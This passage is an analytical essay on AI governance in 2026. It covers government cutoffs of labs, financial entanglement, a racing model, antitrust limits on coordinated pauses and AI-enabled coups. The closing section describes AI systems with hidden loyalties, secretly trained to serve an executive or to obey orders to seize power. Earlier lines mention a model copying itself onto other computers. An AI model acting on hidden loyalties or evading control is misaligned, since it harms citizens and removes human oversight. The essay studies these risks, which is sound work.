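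Access to independent courts gave Anthropic more protection than a contract with a notice period would give Cursor or a SpaceX customer. But the courts were slow. The California decision came 177 days after the designation, and the appeals court's decision came a month later. By then, the 180 days for removing Claude were over or nearly over. The appeals court also excused Hegseth for not notifying the company and hearing its response, as is usually required, because it thought doing so wouldn't have changed his decision.

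### The order to block foreign nationals

In the summer of 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from its most capable models. ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* quotes Jan Karstens, chief technology officer of the software company Avantra, as saying that the only way to comply in time was to switch the models off for everyone. Karstens doesn't work for Anthropic, so his explanation of why it chose a full shutdown deserves some caution.

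The explanation is plausible, though, because a lab usually doesn't know its users' nationalities. Suppose a hospital in Texas employs a German engineer who uses Claude through the hospital's Amazon account. Blocking access from Germany wouldn't affect her, and neither Anthropic nor Amazon would necessarily know that she isn't American. Identifying every such person would require the hospital's help and a lot of time.

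The identity checks that Heim and colleagues favour might have made a narrower response easier, but only if they covered individual users as well as the companies that pay for the service. That would mean collecting the nationality of millions of people, a serious intrusion on their privacy.

An order to keep foreigners away from the most capable models suggests a concern about national security, which may overlap with safety. If a model could help someone attack a power grid, restricting it might prevent a disaster. But nationality is a crude guide to who is dangerous. The order covered harmless foreign researchers as well as spies, and it would have let an American terrorist keep access if Anthropic had been able to apply it as written.

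Customers had little protection. Karstens says that companies prepared to lose any model overnight barely noticed, while the rest had to scramble. In a survey of 500 American executives by Zapier, which sells software for automating work, 47% said their company would stop functioning properly if its main AI supplier shut off. Executives may exaggerate, and Zapier benefits from the worry. Still, a government that switches off a dangerous model will increasingly disrupt hospitals and businesses, which could make officials hesitate when they have good reason to act.

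### Who should be able to cut a lab off

The table compares the four cases.

| Case | Who could cut access | Reason | Alternatives or recourse | Speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SpaceX lease | Either company | None required | Other suppliers, if they have spare machines | 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |
| Cursor | OpenAI | Distrust of Musk's companies, and partly safety | Rival models and other routes to OpenAI's | 76 days' notice, then a new deal |
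| Pentagon ban | The defense secretary | Anthropic's limits on military use | Two courts and all non-Pentagon customers | 180 days |
| Block on foreign nationals | The US government | Keeping top models from foreigners | Other labs' models, for customers | Too fast for a narrower response |

No one in these cases stopped a lab from training a model that its own staff considered dangerous. OpenAI's refusal to give Cursor its newest model came closest to a safety measure, and that dispute ended in a deal. In the Pentagon case, the government used its power against a lab for keeping restrictions that the lab considered necessary. Four cases from one year are too few to establish how governments will usually behave, but they show that the power to cut off a lab already exists in several forms and that safety isn't the usual reason for using it.

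Whether this power reduces catastrophic risk therefore depends on who holds it and what rules they must follow. Sastry and colleagues list centralised power among the main risks of governing compute. They recommend leaving small-scale computing alone, restricting compute only for dangers that society can't deal with afterwards, reviewing the controls periodically, and adding legal safeguards. Hegseth's designation would have been hard to justify under the second recommendation, because the Pentagon could have switched to another supplier whenever Claude refused a task.

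It is harder to make a shutdown both fast and fair. If a model is copying itself onto other companies' computers, officials have to act within hours, before any court could hear the case. The damage from a mistake would be smaller if an order taking a lab's models offline expired after two weeks unless a judge renewed it. At its third-quarter rate of revenue, Anthropic would lose about $2.7 billion in sales during a mistaken two-week shutdown, compared with about $34 billion if it had to wait six months for a ruling, as it did in California.

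Sastry and colleagues also explore requiring several parties to approve a risky training run. Whether this would protect a careful lab depends heavily on the voting rule. If a government, an allied government and an independent safety body all had to agree, any one of them could block the lab out of spite. If two of the three were enough, no single party could block or approve a run. That would protect the lab from one hostile official, but not from two governments that both wanted its safety limits removed.

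## Whether financial entanglement weakens government oversight

A government with the legal power to stop a lab may still be unwilling to use it. If the largest listed companies, their lenders and pension savers depend on a few labs' growth, restraining a lab could cause a recession that voters would blame on the government. People who grow rich from AI can also fund politicians who oppose safety rules.

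Ministers' fear of a crash and AI companies' influence over laws could each exist without the other. Ministers could fear a crash even if no AI company employed a lobbyist, and a company whose failure would harm nobody else could still use its money to win favourable laws.

### How far the money has spread

The biggest borrowers are the hyperscalers, companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google that run the largest networks of data centres. The *Annual Economic Report 2026* from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, puts the five largest hyperscalers' AI investment at more than $1 trillion over 2025 and 2026. Their spending plans are outpacing their earnings, so some have begun to borrow.

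The hyperscalers sell many investment-grade bonds, which rating agencies consider fairly safe. The Bank of England expects them to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, around 8% of all investment-grade company bonds, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The International Monetary Fund puts their share of global issuance at 10%, up from less than 1% in 2024, according to The Business Times' *IMF cites AI slowdown, spiking yields as looming global market risks*. The two institutions may be counting different bonds, but either share is large for a handful of companies.

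The hyperscalers' debts and off-balance-sheet commitments exceed $4 trillion, according to Bank of England figures in Bloomberg's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* (2026). Off-balance-sheet commitments are promises, such as future rent or guarantees, that a company doesn't record as debt. World Journal's *英國央行：AI舉債暴增 金融風險升溫* explains that companies often set up separate entities to raise money for AI projects, and hyperscalers support these entities with leases, purchase agreements and guarantees. Much of the $4 trillion pays for useful buildings and machines, so it isn't a forecast of losses. But BIS notes that data centre leases can contain exit clauses, and if a hyperscaler used one, the lenders would be left with an empty data centre as security for their loans.

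BIS also warns that companies disclose so little about these deals that the same asset could serve as security for several loans. Suppose a data centre worth $50 million secures two $40 million loans from lenders who don't know about each other. Each lender expects to recover its full $40 million if the borrower fails, but the data centre would cover only $50 million of the $80 million they lent. BIS doesn't say how often this has happened.

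Some of the money comes from private credit funds, which lend their investors' money directly to companies. These funds quadrupled their loans to AI and information technology companies in five years, to about 15% of their portfolios. That figure includes ordinary software companies, so the share that depends on AI labs is smaller. Banks and insurers have ties to these funds, so losses could spread to the rest of the financial system.

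Circular financing, in which suppliers fund customers that promise to buy from them, connects the hyperscalers' finances to the labs'. The IMF reviewed 14 such deals made since 2023 and found that they involved about $300 billion of equity and $650 billion of debt, in exchange for $1.4 trillion of promised revenue (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026, *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*).

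If a lab in one of these deals gets into trouble, its backers can lose in several ways at once. Suppose Birch owns $100 million of shares in Alder, the invented lab, and has borrowed $60 million because lenders counted on Alder's promise to buy computing from Birch. A regulator takes Alder's model off the market, and Alder's share price halves. Birch loses $50 million on its shares, its expected sales fall, and its lenders start to doubt that it can repay the $60 million. A pension fund that owns shares and bonds in Birch loses on both.

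### How bad a crash could be

Officials have become more worried over the past year. In October 2025, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, then the IMF's chief economist, said that equity was financing most of the AI boom, so a correction needn't spread to the financial system, according to Realtid's *IMF*. *Financing the AI boom*, a BIS bulletin from January 2026, described the risks to financial stability as moderate. In April the IMF still expected a slowdown in AI investment to have only a modest effect. By October it warned that "the consequences of an AI correction could be global."

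However, two shocks in 2026 did less damage than this warning might suggest. In July, the hedge fund Situational Awareness lost money on AI investments made with a lot of borrowed money, and had to sell assets when its lenders demanded more collateral. In one week in November, companies in the Nasdaq Composite lost more than $4 trillion of market value, though they regained some of it. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) found that spillovers between markets had been limited. But a default by a large lab or hyperscaler would be a more severe test than falling share prices.

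BIS compares the AI boom with the canal and railway manias of the nineteenth century, the electrification boom of the 1920s and the dotcom boom of the 1990s. In each case the technology was real, investors spent more on it than it could repay, and a recession followed. A crash might do more harm now than in 2000 because American households have more of their wealth in shares. Vamvakidis and Wu add that governments have much less room to support the economy after a shock than they had in the past.

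### Zingales's loop

In *Towards a Political Theory of the Firm*, the economist Luigi Zingales (2017) describes a "Medici vicious circle", named after the family that ruled Florence, in which companies use money to gain political power and political power to make more money. A company with market power has more to spend on influence and more reason to want it, because politicians may try to take its profits away. If it wins favourable rules, it can keep out competitors and become richer still. The East India Company, for example, received a 15-year monopoly in 1600 and kept parts of it for 233 years through loans, lobbying and bribes.

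Companies don't always need to spend much to influence government. Google spent $16 million on lobbying in 2014, about 0.02% of its $80 billion revenue. Zingales suggests that large companies often face disorganised opposition, and that officials may hope to work for them later. A hint about a future job is more believable from a company that will clearly survive, so size brings influence even without payment. He therefore recommends judging influence by what companies obtain rather than what they spend. This is sensible but makes the theory hard to disprove, since it is consistent with both high and low spending.

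His most relevant evidence on oversight is a study by Lambert, which found that regulators were 44.7% less likely to start enforcement actions against banks that lobbied. That doesn't prove that lobbying protected the banks, because banks that lobby may differ from others in ways the study couldn't measure.

The loop can also break. American reformers limited corporate donations in 1907, strengthened competition law in 1914 and broke up some of the most powerful financial companies in the 1930s. Independent courts, a free press and rules on campaign money all weaken the loop.

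Akimitsu cites Zingales to explain why concentration in AI's supply chain matters for more than prices. But Akimitsu's own figures put cloud computing and model usage below the American threshold for a highly concentrated market, and the leading AI model changes every few weeks. The labs' market power is much less secure than the East India Company's was. However, Zingales's argument covers any concentration of economic power, such as that of a town's main employer. An industry that supports a large part of national growth could have similar influence even if its companies compete fiercely.

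### What the industry has asked for

In November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested the government could "backstop" the financing of AI infrastructure, meaning that taxpayers would cover some of the lenders' losses. After an outcry, she said she had chosen the wrong word, and Altman said OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said there would be no federal bailout for AI, because if one lab failed, others would take its place. But the month before, OpenAI had asked the government to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres.

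Sacks's answer is evidence against the idea that any single lab is too big to fail. But a promise not to rescue anyone is easy to make before a crisis, and a government might find it harder to keep if several labs and their suppliers were failing together.

AI companies and their backers have also spent money on elections. The political committee Leading the Future raised $125 million in 2025, with the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, among its main donors. It supports a single national policy on AI and opposes separate state rules. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety bill and was running for Congress. The New York Times reported in February 2026 that Meta planned to spend $65 million on state elections.

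Anthropic gave $20 million that month to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. The labs therefore want different things from politicians, and their political spending partly cancels out. But $20 million is less than three hours of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate, so if the labs agreed on what they wanted, they could easily outspend the public interest groups that disagreed.

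The industry's main aim has been to override state AI laws, with mixed results so far. A budget bill would have banned states from enforcing such laws for ten years, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. That December, Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold some federal funds from states. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the order gave the industry much less than the ban would have.

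### The rules governments adopted anyway

About a week after Trump's order, New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, which Bores had sponsored. Legislators finalised it in 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers of the most capable models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support for it. California's comparable law, which Anthropic had endorsed, came into force at the start of 2026.

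These laws show that states can regulate the labs despite the money at stake, but both are weaker than earlier versions. New York cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, which Anthropic earns in about eight minutes. California's governor vetoed a tougher bill in 2024 that would have required outside audits. Some labs may support the new laws partly because they require little beyond what the labs already do.

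The European Union can impose much larger penalties. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue, or about $2 billion for a company earning $68 billion a year. It can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model that poses a serious risk. European governments may find it easier than Washington would to support these measures, because most of the leading labs are American. However, European pension funds also own American shares.

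Reuters reported on 30 September that an official at the US Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers as well as competition, had confirmed an investigation covering Anthropic, OpenAI and other labs. An investigation doesn't stop labs from releasing models, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the government will leave the industry alone.

The day before, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

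A sceptic would say that the companies avoided binding rules by promising to police themselves. A more hopeful reading is that the government persuaded the leading American labs to accept outside auditors, which will make it easier to require audits by law later. We could tell which reading is right by whether Congress makes the promises binding, and by what happens the first time an auditor objects to a profitable model. Even without legislation, the accord could have some legal effect, because the FTC can sue companies that mislead customers about their practices.

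### Whether fear of a crash would stop a safety order

A crash would be an economic disaster, but not a catastrophe in the sense used here. It might lower catastrophic risk by cutting the labs' funding and slowing dangerous research, or raise it by pushing a desperate lab to release a model too early. The more direct danger is that a government learns a model is dangerous and doesn't restrict it because it fears how investors will react.

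Something similar has happened in banking. In 2012 HSBC admitted to failures that had let drug cartels launder money, and paid $1.9 billion to settle the case without a criminal conviction. British officials had warned Washington that a prosecution could threaten financial stability. The following year, the US attorney general, Eric Holder, told senators that some banks had grown so large that they were difficult to prosecute, because doing so might harm the economy.

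Governments also have an economic reason to treat AI gently. The Irish Times' *International Monetary Fund warns of AI-driven market correction in global economy* (2026) quotes the IMF as saying that AI has helped offset the economic drag from the war in the Middle East. BIS cites some estimates that AI-related investment contributed about one percentage point to US economic growth in 2025. The economy would lose that contribution if the investment merely stopped growing, and would do worse if it fell.

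But a safety order can be much less drastic than closing a bank. Losing its licence could have made HSBC collapse within days, whereas Anthropic has enough cash to survive a three-month withdrawal of all its models. OpenAI's 11-day halt in September didn't set off a crisis. The $4 trillion that Nasdaq companies lost in a week was about twice Anthropic's entire value when it listed, although a bankruptcy would hurt lenders more than a fall in share prices would. Fear of a crash better explains why a government might refuse to halt every lab for a year than why it would refuse to delay one model.

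The US government has also acted against a leading lab. It banned Anthropic from Pentagon work and ordered it to block foreign nationals from its most capable models. Neither action was mainly about preventing accidents, and Anthropic wasn't yet publicly traded. Officials might be more careful with a company that millions of savers now own.

Financial regulators, at least, haven't ignored the technology's dangers. In the same report that warned about AI debt, the Bank of England said recent incidents had shown how hard AI agents are to control. Milliken and Seers report in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* that the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, called for more international cooperation, including with China, to test models before and after release. But central bankers don't face elections, and they can't order a lab to withdraw a model.

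There is no public record of a government declining to restrict a dangerous model because it feared a financial crash. Officials would rarely admit to such a decision, so the lack of a record is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened. For now, the claim that this fear weakens oversight is based mainly on the banking precedent and on governments' interest in growth. There is somewhat better evidence that political pressure weakens safety rules, since the laws did become milder, though legislators may also have had honest doubts about the stricter versions.

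The concern that financial entanglement weakens oversight would be more reasonable if the labs' debts kept growing. Vamvakidis and Wu recommend requiring banks to hold more capital against loans to the AI sector and limiting how much they can lend to it. Their aim is to protect the financial system, but these rules would also make it easier for a government to stop a dangerous model, because fewer banks would be in trouble if the lab couldn't repay its loans.

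## Whether fewer developers would be safer

Suppliers and governments rarely stop a lab for safety reasons, so safety depends heavily on the labs' own decisions. The best argument for having fewer labs is that a lab with close rivals will cut its safety work to stay ahead. Suppose two invented labs, Alder and Elm, are each about to release a model that might help someone build a pathogen. If only Alder waits for more tests, it loses customers to Elm, and the public still faces the danger from Elm's model. Elm's managers can reason the same way, so both labs release early, although each would have preferred that both wait.

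Game theorists call this trap a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the term to the frontier labs.

### The race model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned the argument into a small mathematical model. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI, and four quantities determine what happens:

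- n is the number of teams.
- c is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and µ. If µ is large, skill mostly decides the race. If µ is small, a team can win by cutting safety.
- s is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
- e is enmity, from 0 (a team doesn't mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

The team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, so the risk of disaster depends only on the winner's precautions. Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e and a disaster at 0.

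The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing its own choice alone. In the simplest case, nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than losing to an equally safe rival, so it gains ε × se/µ. But its AI is now ε more likely to cause a disaster, which matters only if the team wins, so the expected cost is ε/n. At the equilibrium the gain equals the cost:

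se/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en), and the risk of disaster is 1 − µ/(en)

If µ is at least as large as en, every team chooses total safety and the risk is zero.

If µ = 1 and enmity e = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of s = 1/2, and the risk of disaster is 50%. Five teams each choose s = 1/5, and the risk is 80%. A team facing four rivals gains as much from cutting safety as a team facing one, but it worries less about the danger because its own AI is less likely to be the one that fails. Halving the enmity would eliminate the risk with two teams and reduce it to 60% with five.

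The result changes when teams know more about capabilities. The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues with e = 1.

| What each team knows | µ = 1, two teams | µ = 1, five teams | µ = 10, two teams | µ = 10, five teams |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No team's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Every team's | 67% | 83% | 9.7% | 21.9% |

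More knowledge never lowers the risk in this table, a result that surprised Armstrong and colleagues. In one case, when teams know only their own capability, five teams can be safer than two, because the weak teams take the risks and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one. At full enmity, though, this happens only when µ is above about 7.3, where the risk is already down to 2.5%.

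In *To Regulate or Not* (2020), Han, Pereira and colleagues found that the length of the race also matters. They modelled a race over many rounds, in which careless teams move faster but risk setbacks and punishment. Teams that ignore safety tend to win short races, and regulation may then be necessary, but in a long race society would benefit from more risk-taking under some conditions. They concluded that imposing the same rules in every case could do harm.

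### How well the model fits today's labs

Nobody can measure µ or e for a real lab, so the percentages aren't forecasts. But the model is useful for showing which conditions make competition dangerous, and today's labs meet some of them.

Labs know a fair amount about one another's capabilities, because outsiders test released models and publish the scores. In the version of the model where all capabilities are known, the leader's safety equals its lead over the second team divided by e, the level of enmity between teams. At full enmity, a lead of 0.2 gives a safety level of 0.2 and an 80% risk of disaster. The top place on Epoch AI's capabilities index changes hands every few weeks, so actual leads appear to be small. Once capabilities are fixed, teams below second place have no effect in this version, so closing the three weakest of five labs would leave the risk unchanged, while merging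 the top two could reduce it.

The assumption of a single winner fits less well, because several labs sell advanced models at the same time and a lab that falls behind one month can lead the next. Labs are therefore less desperate to win any one race. But if each lab could cause a disaster, the total risk rises with the number of labs even without a race. If each has an independent 10% chance of causing one, the chance of at least one disaster is 19% with two labs and 41% with five. A single winner would become more plausible if AI systems could build their own successors, since a small lead might then grow quickly.

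Labs sometimes trade safety for speed, since a month of extra testing delays them by a month. But carelessness can also cause delays, as when OpenAI halted training after the Hugging Face attack. In the model, the only penalty for poor safety is the disaster itself, so teams never get a warning that makes them more careful. Real labs do get warnings, but a warning helps only if a dangerous system fails in a small way before it fails in a large one.

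Armstrong and colleagues also left out regulators. If a regulator could disqualify any team with a safety level below 0.8, then with µ = 1 and e = 1, teams would choose 0.8 whether there were two or five, and the risk would be 20% in both cases. An enforced minimum would therefore protect the public better than removing three of the five teams. Europe can order the withdrawal of a dangerous model, but the US government has shown little interest in such a minimum. On 3 December the US Justice Department said that it would not be a "general regulator" of AI development or deployment (Smalley, 2026, *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*).

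Customers could in principle do some of a regulator's work. Loupia (2026) reports in *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* that Mark Zuckerberg has argued customers won't buy dangerous products. This is good reason to expect labs to fix a model that leaks a hospital's records, but little reason to expect them to prevent a pandemic, because most of the victims would never have bought anything from the lab.

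### Investors who own shares in rival labs

Shared owners might slow a race between AI developers even if none of them merge. Under the common-ownership hypothesis, an investor that owns shares in competing companies prefers them to compete less, because each company gains partly at the others' expense. In *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (2018), Azar, Schmalz and Tecu tested this on US airlines, which often had the same large fund managers as shareholders. The researchers found that ticket prices rose on routes where common ownership increased, and estimated that common ownership had raised prices by 3% to 7%.

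Other economists dispute that common ownership of airlines raises fares. The measure of common ownership used to support that claim combines who owns the airlines with each airline's share of a route. Dennis, Gerardi and Schenone (2022) found that the market shares, not the ownership, accounted for the measure's link with prices. It is also unclear how a fund that owns 5% of an airline would persuade the airline's managers to charge more.

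Applied to AI, the hypothesis implies that investors with stakes in competing labs would slow the race. Suppose Birch owns a tenth of two labs, Alder and Elm. If Alder launched early, it would gain $100 million and Elm would lose $120 million. Birch would gain $10 million on its Alder stake and lose $12 million on its Elm stake, so it would prefer Alder to wait. But Birch also sells computing. If the early launch led the labs to buy more of it, and Birch made another $10 million in profit, Birch would be $8 million better off and would want the race to continue.

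Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia have stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic and sell computing or chips. Google's position is different because it owns all of DeepMind and about an eighth of Anthropic. If DeepMind took $100 million of profit from Anthropic by launching first, Google would lose about $13 million on its Anthropic shares and be about $87 million ahead. Google therefore has a strong reason to want Anthropic to slow down but almost no reason to slow DeepMind.

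No public record shows any of these four companies using its stakes to slow a race between labs. The documents from Musk's lawsuit show Microsoft urging OpenAI to sell sooner. A shared owner that tried to slow the race could face legal trouble under competition law, which is more lenient towards investors who hold shares purely as an investment. An investor that told each of two labs that the other had promised to slow down would probably lose that protection and could become a defendant itself.

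### The calls to slow down in 2026

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on technological risks, called for a six-month pause in training. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, notes that tens of thousands of people signed the call but no lab paused, because none could be confident that the others would follow. In 2026, the labs' own staff and executives began asking for a way to slow down together. In June, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

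On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of leading labs published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026) and to support an international effort to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. It did not commit anyone to slowing down, which made it easier to sign.

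Dario Amodei went further on 12 September in an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". The law firm Holland & Knight summarises his three steps in *AI Pacing Agreements*:

1. Independent evaluators, such as METR, work inside each lab with access similar to an employee's.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on common limits. For example, a model that can break into computer systems on its own might have to pass certain tests before its developer continues.
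3. Governments, including undemocratic ones, agree on limits and inspect one another's compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. For the second, Amodei wanted the government to mediate between the labs or issue a "narrow waiver" of competition law for some safety conversations.

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis all agreed that day (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Others were hostile. Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX" (Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*). The state newspaper China Daily objected to safety rules that excluded China, and Amodei had indeed written that he wanted to widen the American lead. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the incumbents of trying to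 shape regulation in their own favour.

Gomez has a commercial interest of his own, but his complaint is reasonable. A limit on computing could restrict the leading companies most, since they use the most, while an expensive certification test would hurt small companies most. The essay's critics and supporters could therefore both be right about different versions of the plan.

### What competition law allows

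A lab can legally slow down by itself, but an agreement between competitors to slow down together may violate antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law on agreements between competitors, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually apply the rule of reason, weighing an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. Some agreements, however, are illegal per se, meaning that courts condemn them without considering the reasons for them. Agreements between competitors to restrict output, such as a promise by two labs not to release new models before October, usually fall into this group.

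Felstead uses a scheme by Alaga and Schuett to show how the legal risk depends on the design of a pause. In their scheme, a lab whose model fails a test for dangerous abilities pauses work on it and notifies the other labs, which pause work on similar models until they have dealt with the danger. If each lab decides for itself whether to pause, the legal risk is low because there is no agreement. A formal contract between the labs carries the most risk. The risk is in between if each lab separately hires the same auditor, who decides when pauses start. Commitments, inspections and penalties for cheating make a pause more likely to last, but they also make it easier for a plaintiff to prove that the labs had an agreement.

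Labs can't count on safety as a defence either. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' association that had banned its members from competing on price, on the grounds that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". AI may be different, as Felstead acknowledges, because a catastrophe would mainly hurt people who never bought the product. But a lab's lawyers would still have to prepare for triple damages and years in court.

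Subscribers to the labs' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI business and Google six days after Amodei's essay. Huamani reports that the subscribers accept each company's right to slow down alone, but object to an agreement between the companies that would make their subscriptions less valuable. Their case relies heavily on public statements, and agreeing with a competitor's essay is very different from signing a contract with that competitor. However, even a weak lawsuit gives cautious lawyers a reason to cancel meetings between the labs.

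European law raises similar problems. *AI & Antitrust* (Hua and Belfield, 2021) examines fourteen ways that AI developers might cooperate and concludes that several could break Article 101 of the EU treaty, which prohibits agreements that restrict competition. Article 101 exempts agreements that promote technical progress, provided consumers get a fair share of the benefit and the restrictions are indispensable. Loupia points to a 2021 case in which the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum. The case shows that an agreement about technology can be illegal even if nobody fixes a price. But the carmakers had agreed to make their products worse for the public, which is the opposite of what a real safety agreement would aim to do.

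US officials have so far offered encouragement but no antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chair, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both regulation and an exemption, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. A month earlier, he had described competition between AI developers as "pretty ferocious" and cited their almost weekly releases as evidence that it was healthy (Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026)). Armstrong and colleagues would consider such a close race dangerous.

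Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's competition division, invited the labs to bring him their concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* says he also mentioned a 2014 official statement on cybersecurity as a possible template. That statement reassured companies that sharing technical information about attacks was unlikely to break the law. Labs could use the same reasoning to warn one another about a way of tricking AI models into helping with weapons, but it doesn't settle whether they may agree on when to release a model or how much computing power to use in training it. Even with official guidance, private plaintiffs could still sue.

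Most of the competition experts polled for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an antitrust exemption but thought guidance would help. One warned that industries have often used safety as an excuse for anticompetitive standards. OpenAI doesn't think it needs a waiver to discuss safety with Anthropic and Google, and by mid-September it had been doing so for several weeks. Amodei's request makes more sense for his second step, because limiting training is much closer to restricting output than discussing test results is.

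Felstead's preferred solution is for Congress to require developers to stop when a model crosses certain thresholds. That would avoid the problem, because the labs would be obeying a law instead of conspiring with one another, but Congress seems unlikely to pass such a law soon.

### Easier to agree, harder to check

A small group of labs would find it easier to keep an agreement. If each lab had a 90% chance of honouring a pause, independently of the others, a group of two would all honour it 81% of the time, and a group of five 59% of the time. Inspectors would also have fewer buildings to visit.

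However, a small group can more easily agree on something harmful. The members might promise to test thoroughly and then quietly accept weak tests, or set a standard that keeps out a more careful newcomer. Suppose a lab conceals a serious danger, and each of the other labs has an independent 30% chance of discovering and revealing it. The chance that at least one reveals it is 76% with four other labs but 30% with only one, and lower still if the two labs have agreed not to criticise each other. Having fewer labs also means having fewer teams with the skill and computing power to build a defence against a model that has gone wrong.

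Amodei has acknowledged some of this danger, telling an interviewer that he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with how much power AI companies had accumulated (Fortune, 2026). The EU's top competition official has argued that competition between AI companies reduces risk (Law360, *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*).

Independent evaluators could ease the trade-off, because they can check a lab's safeguards without competing with it. METR and Redwood Research, for example, found weaknesses in OpenAI's safeguards. Amodei's first step would give such organisations regular access, and it requires no agreement between competitors. But an evaluator depends on the lab for access, and it can't build a competing model if the lab ignores its warnings.

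Even if fewer developers would be safer, an agreement to slow down is a less drastic way to reduce the risk than a merger. Labs can let an agreement expire if it turns out to protect them more than the public, but separating two labs that have combined their staff, models and computing would be slow and difficult.

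## Whether a few people could take and keep power

Having fewer labs might make a race less dangerous, but it would also leave fewer people in a position to refuse if someone tried to use advanced AI to seize a country. This is the most serious worry about concentration. A small group would have to take power and then keep it for a very long time, and the second step requires much stronger assumptions than the first.

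### Why a coup might need fewer people

Anyone who seizes a country today needs accomplices. Sixty troops deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and ten soldiers carried out a coup in Ghana in 1981, but groups that small succeed only if the rest of the army does not intervene. Afterwards the new ruler needs police, civil servants and workers, any of whom may refuse to cooperate.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought study by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that AI could remove this need. It considers systems that outperform the best human experts at designing weapons, planning, persuading people and hacking, and that can control robots well enough to replace soldiers. Nobody has built a system that can do all of this. If someone did, the study argues that three things would make coups easier.

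One way a few people could take and keep power is through an AI workforce loyal to a single leader. Suppose an army buys robots that its contractor has trained to obey both the law and the head of state, without specifying which takes priority. If the president ordered them to surround parliament, they might do it, where human soldiers might have stayed in their barracks. Strikes would also lose much of their force, because AI systems could do the strikers' jobs.

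AI systems could also have hidden loyalties. A lab's chief executive might tell its AI researchers to build the next model so that it secretly serves him. That model would help build its successors, and one of those might eventually design the software for the army's drones. The army would test the drones carefully, but the tampering would have happened years earlier inside the lab. Today this would be very hard to hide, because it would take a lot of skilled work by people who could report it. Hiding it would be easier if AI systems did that work.

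The remaining danger is exclusive access to the most powerful capabilities. A lab may have good safety reasons to keep its best hacking model from the public, and later from most of its own staff. Its executives could still demand full access, as could senior government officials on grounds of national security.

Forethought concludes that safeguards could make the risk of a coup very low if people start work on them early. Labs can train models to refuse to help with a coup, and methods for finding hidden loyalties will improve. A leader planning a coup could remove many of these safeguards, but wouldn't have the authority to remove others, such as government oversight. Plotters would also be taking a risk, because an AI with hidden goals of its own might help them take power and then take it from them.

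### What money and chips add

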